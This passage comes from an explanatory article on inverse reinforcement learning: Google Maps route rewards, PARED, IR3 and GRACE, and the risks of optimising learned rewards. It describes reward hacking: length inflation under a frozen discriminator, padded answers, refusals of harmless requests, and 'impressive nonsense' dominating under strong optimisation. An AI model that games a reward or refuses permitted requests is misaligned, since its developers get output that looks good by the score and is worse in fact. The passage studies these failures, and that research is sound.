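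Hong and colleagues also tested their conclusion on people. Ten volunteers played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the learner had to infer where the pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gave the learner a series of models of the players, ranging from near-perfect play to this imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the better the learner located the pad. This is encouraging evidence that better models of people lead to better inferred rewards, but the learner was already given that the players wanted to land on the pad, and had to infer only a single number, the pad's horizontal position.

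## Do learned rewards hold up in use and under optimisation?

The learner in the Lunar Lander study had to infer a single number, whereas Google inferred 360 million for its route planner from 110 million recorded trips. As of August 2026, Rawat and Rust knew of no larger published real-world application of IRL. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports that the learned reward improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

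The measure behind these figures is strict. A suggested route counts as correct only if it matches the driver's actual route on every road segment, and the average car trip had about 100 segments. The worldwide results for cars were:

| How the planner chose routes | Exact matches | Average overlap with the driver's route |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.9% | 65.4% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 69.1% |
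| Learned reward | 49.6% | 72.1% |

The hand-tuned penalties cover features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. The rise from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent is just under 7 percentage points, a relative gain of 16 per cent. The 24 per cent gain is also relative, and applies to scooters and other two-wheelers. The paper calls this gain global, but the researchers had no worldwide data for two-wheelers and measured it in nine metropolitan areas.

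*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) mentions live experiments with users but gives no figures for them. The published numbers therefore measure agreement with drivers, not whether drivers were better off. The drivers also had navigation switched on, so some were presumably following a route the app had suggested.

The training method is related to maximum entropy IRL. Soft planning over every possible route takes a lot of compute, so the simulated driver uses it only for the first few road segments and then follows the single best route to the destination. Ten soft steps gave the most accurate routes and made training 70 per cent faster than with maximum entropy. But the gain in accuracy was tiny. In the nine areas, Bayesian IRL, maximum entropy and the new method all matched between 49.9 and 50.3 per cent of car trips.

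The form of the reward mattered more. With the new method, a weighted sum of road features matched 45.5 per cent of trips, against 42.7 per cent for the hand-tuned penalties. Most of the remaining gain came from giving every road segment its own extra term, and these terms make up nearly all of the 360 million parameters. For example, the map listed a gated street in Nottingham as private, so the app sent people on a long detour, but the gate is almost never closed and drivers kept using the street. IRL learned a large bonus for that segment, which cancelled the map's error.

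This correction is useful, but anyone who read the reward as a list of what drivers value would wrongly conclude that they like this gate. The paper acknowledges that the method will learn some rewards that don't reflect what travellers want, because some of the recorded routes were poor.

### Why routes are a favourable case

The ambiguity that caused trouble in the Home and Work example does no harm here. The terms that potential shaping adds along a trip cancel except at the start and the destination, where they are the same for every route. Two rewards that differ only by shaping therefore produce the same recommended route for every trip.

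Training also tests the reward with something close to the planner that will later use it. If the current reward sends the simulated driver down a road that real drivers avoid, the road's expected use exceeds its observed use, and the next gradient step lowers its reward. Mistakes that the planner would exploit therefore tend to show up during training. The segment terms start at zero and are penalised for their size, so if the data contain little information about a road, its reward stays close to what its general features give it.

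Google also knows the map, the destination and, barring map errors, where each turn leads. The planner can return only real routes between two points, and a driver who dislikes one can ignore it. Using the reward also takes little computation, because Google computes it once for each segment, stores the results, and finds the best route with an ordinary graph search.

### A language model's answer as a demonstration

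Text generation fits the same framework. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the transition is certain because the token is added to the end of the text. Supervised fine-tuning, a standard step in training chatbots, raises the probability of each token in an expert's answer. This is imitation learning, with the usual drawback that it leaves no reward to inspect or reuse. In 2024, Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues studied scalable IRL as an alternative to supervised fine-tuning.

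A simpler version treats the whole answer as one action, so a trajectory is just a prompt and its answer. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, use this version in a method called PARED. It works as follows:

1. Eight numbers describe each answer. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, which a separate language model assigns. Five measure how much the answer draws on each of five topics, which an algorithm finds by grouping words. The last is length.
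2. A discriminator estimates the probability D that an answer came from the expert and not from the model in training. It is a logistic regression on the eight numbers, their squares and their products in pairs, so it has 44 weights that anyone can read.
3. The reward is log D. An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being the expert's earns −0.22, and one with a 20 per cent chance earns −1.61.
4. The model trains on this reward, with a penalty for drifting from its starting behaviour. The discriminator keeps refitting to the model's latest answers.

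This is adversarial imitation with a deliberately weak discriminator, which can reward only what the eight numbers measure. GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 demonstrations, although the paper's title suggests a human expert. Half were for adults and half for children, and each audience had its own discriminator.

The model in training was Qwen2.5-3B, a small one. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared its answers with those of the original Qwen on 400 new prompts for each audience. It judged every pair in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the verdict changed with the order. The table gives the share of wins without ties:

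| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% | – |
| Fine-tuning, then helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward | 73.8% | – |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer the expert's answer to one of its own, without an explicit reward. DPO's 95 per cent interval overlaps slightly with PARED's, so PARED's lead over DPO is less certain than its lead over fine-tuning alone.

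The method in the last row uses the same helpfulness and harmlessness scores as PARED but pushes them as high as possible, and the model ends up worse than after fine-tuning alone. PARED instead learns from the demonstrations how much of each quality an expert's answer tends to have, which improved the result by 12 points on this model.

On a second small model, Gemma 3 4B, the order reversed. PARED raised the win rate after fine-tuning from 50.1 to 61.8 per cent, but the plain scores raised it to 75.9. Together, the results are fairly good evidence that demonstrations contain something useful beyond what fine-tuning extracts, but whether a learned reward beat a simple hand-chosen one depended on the model. All the results rely on one judge, whose stylistic preferences may account for part of the gains, and the intervals don't cover variation between training runs.

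### Choosing among answers, and the pull of length

A reward can also pick the best of several finished answers, with no further training. Wiliński and colleagues had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, write 16 answers to each prompt, and compared the highest-scoring answer with another chosen at random. Given one expert answer and one from the model, the discriminators scored the expert's higher 83 per cent of the time for adults and 91 per cent for children. But the highest-scoring answer won only 58.2 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties.

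This is partly because the 16 answers were very similar. The discriminator had also learned to tell GPT-5.1's answers from GPT-OSS-20B's, and the features that separate those don't necessarily separate a good GPT-OSS-20B answer from a mediocre one.

A worse problem appeared when the researchers fitted the discriminator once, froze it and trained the model on the resulting reward. The discriminator had learned that longer answers were more likely to be the expert's. The model's answers averaged 574 tokens after fine-tuning, compared with 532 for the demonstrations, and grew to 1,480 during training on the frozen reward. The length terms in the adult discriminator are enough for that growth to multiply the odds of passing for an expert by more than ten. By the end, the discriminator scored the model's answers above the real expert's over 90 per cent of the time, while the win rate had fallen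 to 58.1 per cent, from 79.0 before this training.

Refitting the discriminator stopped this. Once the model's answers became too long, length no longer distinguished expert answers, so refitting changed its weight and answers settled at around 650 tokens. Removing length from the features worked almost as well (83.7 per cent with a frozen discriminator and 84.6 with refitting). The readable weights made the shortcut easy to find, although most researchers would have checked length first anyway.

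The refitted reward, however, depends on what the model currently does, and like GAIL's, it would become constant if the model ever matched the expert on all eight features. It guides training well but can't serve as a lasting description of what the expert values. It is also unclear why it works. Training with PARED after fine-tuning moved the model's features further from the expert's overall, even as the judge came to prefer the model's answers.

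### Recovering the reward behind a finished model

Researchers can apply the same tools to a trained model to find out what its training rewarded. Joselowitz and colleagues did this in 2024 for models trained with human feedback. According to Wiliński and colleagues, Joselowitz's team used a maximum-margin method to learn a reward from the models' internal activity, then trained other models on that reward.

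Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, compare a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. In theory, that training multiplies the probability of each answer by the exponential of its reward, divided by a constant β that sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point. Solving for the reward gives:

reward = β · log(probability after ÷ probability before) + a constant for the prompt

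With β at 1, an answer whose probability rose from 1 to 4 per cent has a reward about 1.4 (log 4) higher than one whose probability didn't change. In practice, Beigi and colleagues train a network to pick out the later model's answer from a set that also contains four of the earlier model's answers. The score the network learns to give is the recovered reward.

The test used copies of Llama-2-7B trained with five known reward models, so the recovered rewards could be compared with the true ones. They ranked answers similarly, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. New models trained on the recovered rewards won 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons with the originals, so the two were hard to tell apart.

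To look for reward hacking, Beigi and colleagues split the recovered reward into a sum of many small features. They then marked the features that contributed unusually heavily to the scores of answers known to be hacked, such as padded answers or refusals of harmless requests. The marked features scored a random hacked answer higher than a random normal one 86 to 91 per cent of the time, compared with 68 to 72 per cent for the reward used in training. For overlong answers, a simple rule about length did so 79 per cent of the time. Retraining with a penalty on the marked features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly.

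The method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of hacking to start with, so it can find more cases of a kind of hacking that somebody has already noticed, but it is much less likely to reveal a new kind.

### What a recovered reward reveals about a model's aims

The formula above gives a reward for any two models that can produce the same answers, however they came about. If somebody fine-tuned a model on Victorian novels without using any reward, the formula would still return a reward for sounding Victorian. This is the myopic reward in a slightly different form. It describes how behaviour changed and would fit just as well if the model had no aims, so it need not be what the model wants. Beigi and colleagues accept that many rewards fit the same model, and they ask only for one that explains the change.

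The tests with known rewards do support a narrower claim, that the method can recover much of what the training rewarded. That is useful to an auditor who has the model but not the training records, but it doesn't show what the model learned from that reward. An auditor who watched the CoinRun agent in its training levels could recover a reward for reaching the coin, which would match the true training reward exactly. The agent would still run past the coin if somebody moved it. To discover this, the auditor would have to think of making levels where the coin is not at the end, and then watch the agent in them.

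The unknown constant for each prompt is a smaller limitation. The network learns only to compare answers to the same prompt, and the data don't determine whether a good answer about tax is worth more than one about cooking, so the recovered reward shouldn't be used to infer which subjects a model favours.

### Rewards written as code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) makes the reward easier to inspect by having a language model write it as a Python program. The search resembles *Eureka* but needs no fitness function for the task. It scores programs by how well they separate an expert's states from a random agent's. The language model revises the programs using the states they got wrong, and the best programs go on to the next round. In some experiments, an agent then trains on the best program, and its behaviour provides new negative examples.

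BabyAI is a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as opening a door of a given colour. From eight expert demonstrations per task, *GRACE* produced reward programs that separated new expert and random states perfectly on all 20 tasks. Agents trained on these programs usually did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, and much better than GAIL, which had 2,000 demonstrations per task. The results were closer on simulated robots, where *GRACE* did better than GAIL on the four-legged ant but worse on the humanoid, whose state consists of too many numbers for the language model to reason about easily.

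Readable code helps most when the training data contain a shortcut. For some phone tasks, such as setting a timer, the positive examples came from the Clock app and the negative ones from other apps. A program that only checked whether the Clock app was open would separate the two sets well but be worthless as a reward. A programmer could spot that mistake in the code, but in a neural network it might go unnoticed until an agent exploited it.

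*GRACE* also gives a clear example of an accurate reward training a poor agent. On one of the new BabyAI tasks, opening a matching door, agents trained on the perfectly accurate program succeeded 35 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent with the true reward. On another, opening two doors, the program was correct but gave so little guidance along the way that agents got stuck. They learned the task after the researchers told the language model to make the reward rise steadily along the expert's path.

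### Why an accurate reward can still produce bad behaviour

Accuracy usually means the share of answer pairs that a reward ranks correctly, regardless of how far apart the scores are. A reward that gives 5.001 to a good answer and 5.000 to a bad one ranks the pair correctly, but an agent can barely learn from the difference. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slow when the reward gives the model's own answers nearly equal scores, and that a much less accurate reward can work better.

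An agent can learn quickly from a reward that is accurate nearly everywhere and still behave badly, which is more dangerous than learning slowly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics involved, explains that the average error matters less than the error on the answers the model ends up choosing. Optimisation favours answers with high learned rewards, and some of those rewards are high because of errors.

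Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer to some question:

| Answer | Share before training | True value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 5 | 5 |
| Excellent | 9.9% | 8 | 8 |
| Impressive nonsense | 0.1% | 0 | 12 |

The learned reward is exactly right for 999 answers in 1,000. It correctly ranks about 99 per cent of pairs that contain two different kinds of answer. A test set of 500 random pairs would contain, on average, one pair that included the nonsense.

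Now train the model on this reward with the usual penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. As in the analysis of *IR3*, the best policy multiplies each share by exp(reward/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here τ is the strength of the penalty, so a smaller τ means harder optimisation:

| τ | Share of nonsense | Average learned reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
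| Before training | 0.1% | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 2% | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 28% | 8.4 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 97% | 11.9 | 0.3 |

Mild optimisation against a learned reward helps, because it moves the model towards excellent answers faster than towards nonsense. Stronger optimisation undoes this gain and then destroys almost all the value. The learned reward keeps rising throughout, so someone who watched only that would miss the decline.

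*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that, because training reweights answers exponentially, a test of the reward should weight the reward's errors in the same way. In the example, the nonsense makes up 0.1 per cent of an ordinary test and 97 per cent of a test weighted for τ = 0.5. But estimating this weighted error from ordinary answers requires a very large sample, because nearly all the weight falls on answers that rarely appear.

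Choosing the best of several answers carries the same risk in a milder form. The nonsense appears and is chosen 1.6 per cent of the time when there are 16 answers, and 63 per cent of the time when there are 1,000.

Fluri and colleagues show in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward can fit its training data closely and still leave the agent with high regret, which is the shortfall from the best achievable result. Low regret can be guaranteed if the reward's error is small everywhere. For example, if the reward is never off by more than 0.5 on any answer, the answer it ranks highest can be at most 1 worse than the best answer, since it may overrate its top choice by 0.5 and underrate the best answer by 0.5. But a test set can show only that errors are small on the answers it contains, and nobody can test every answer a model might give.

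### Limiting the damage

One remedy is to keep collecting data as the policy changes. At τ = 1, more than a quarter of the model's answers are nonsense, so new human comparisons would reveal the problem at once. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward during optimisation without new comparisons, by giving more weight to old ones that resemble what the model now produces. This improved results on summarising and chat, but it can't help with an answer that was missing from the old data. PARED's refitting avoids that problem because its negative examples come from the model itself and need no human labels.

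Another remedy is to train several reward models and average their scores, or to subtract a penalty where they disagree. If five models with different random errors score the nonsense at 12, 1, 3, 0 and 4, the average is 4 and the excellent answer wins. But if all five learned from the same raters, and those raters found the nonsense impressive, all five will score it at 12, leaving no disagreement to penalise. A designer can also optimise less, as with τ = 2 in the example, but it is hard to tell where to stop without knowing the true values.

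Stopping early also limits what a system can achieve. Skalse argues in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* that maximising a reward is the only way of giving an AI system goals that isn't limited by what people already know how to do. A chess program that copies strong players may become slightly better than they are, but it won't invent a new style of play. Google's planner doesn't need to go beyond its demonstrators, because a good route is one that drivers would take anyway. A system meant to surpass people has to choose actions that nobody has demonstrated, and the learned reward is least supported by data for those actions.
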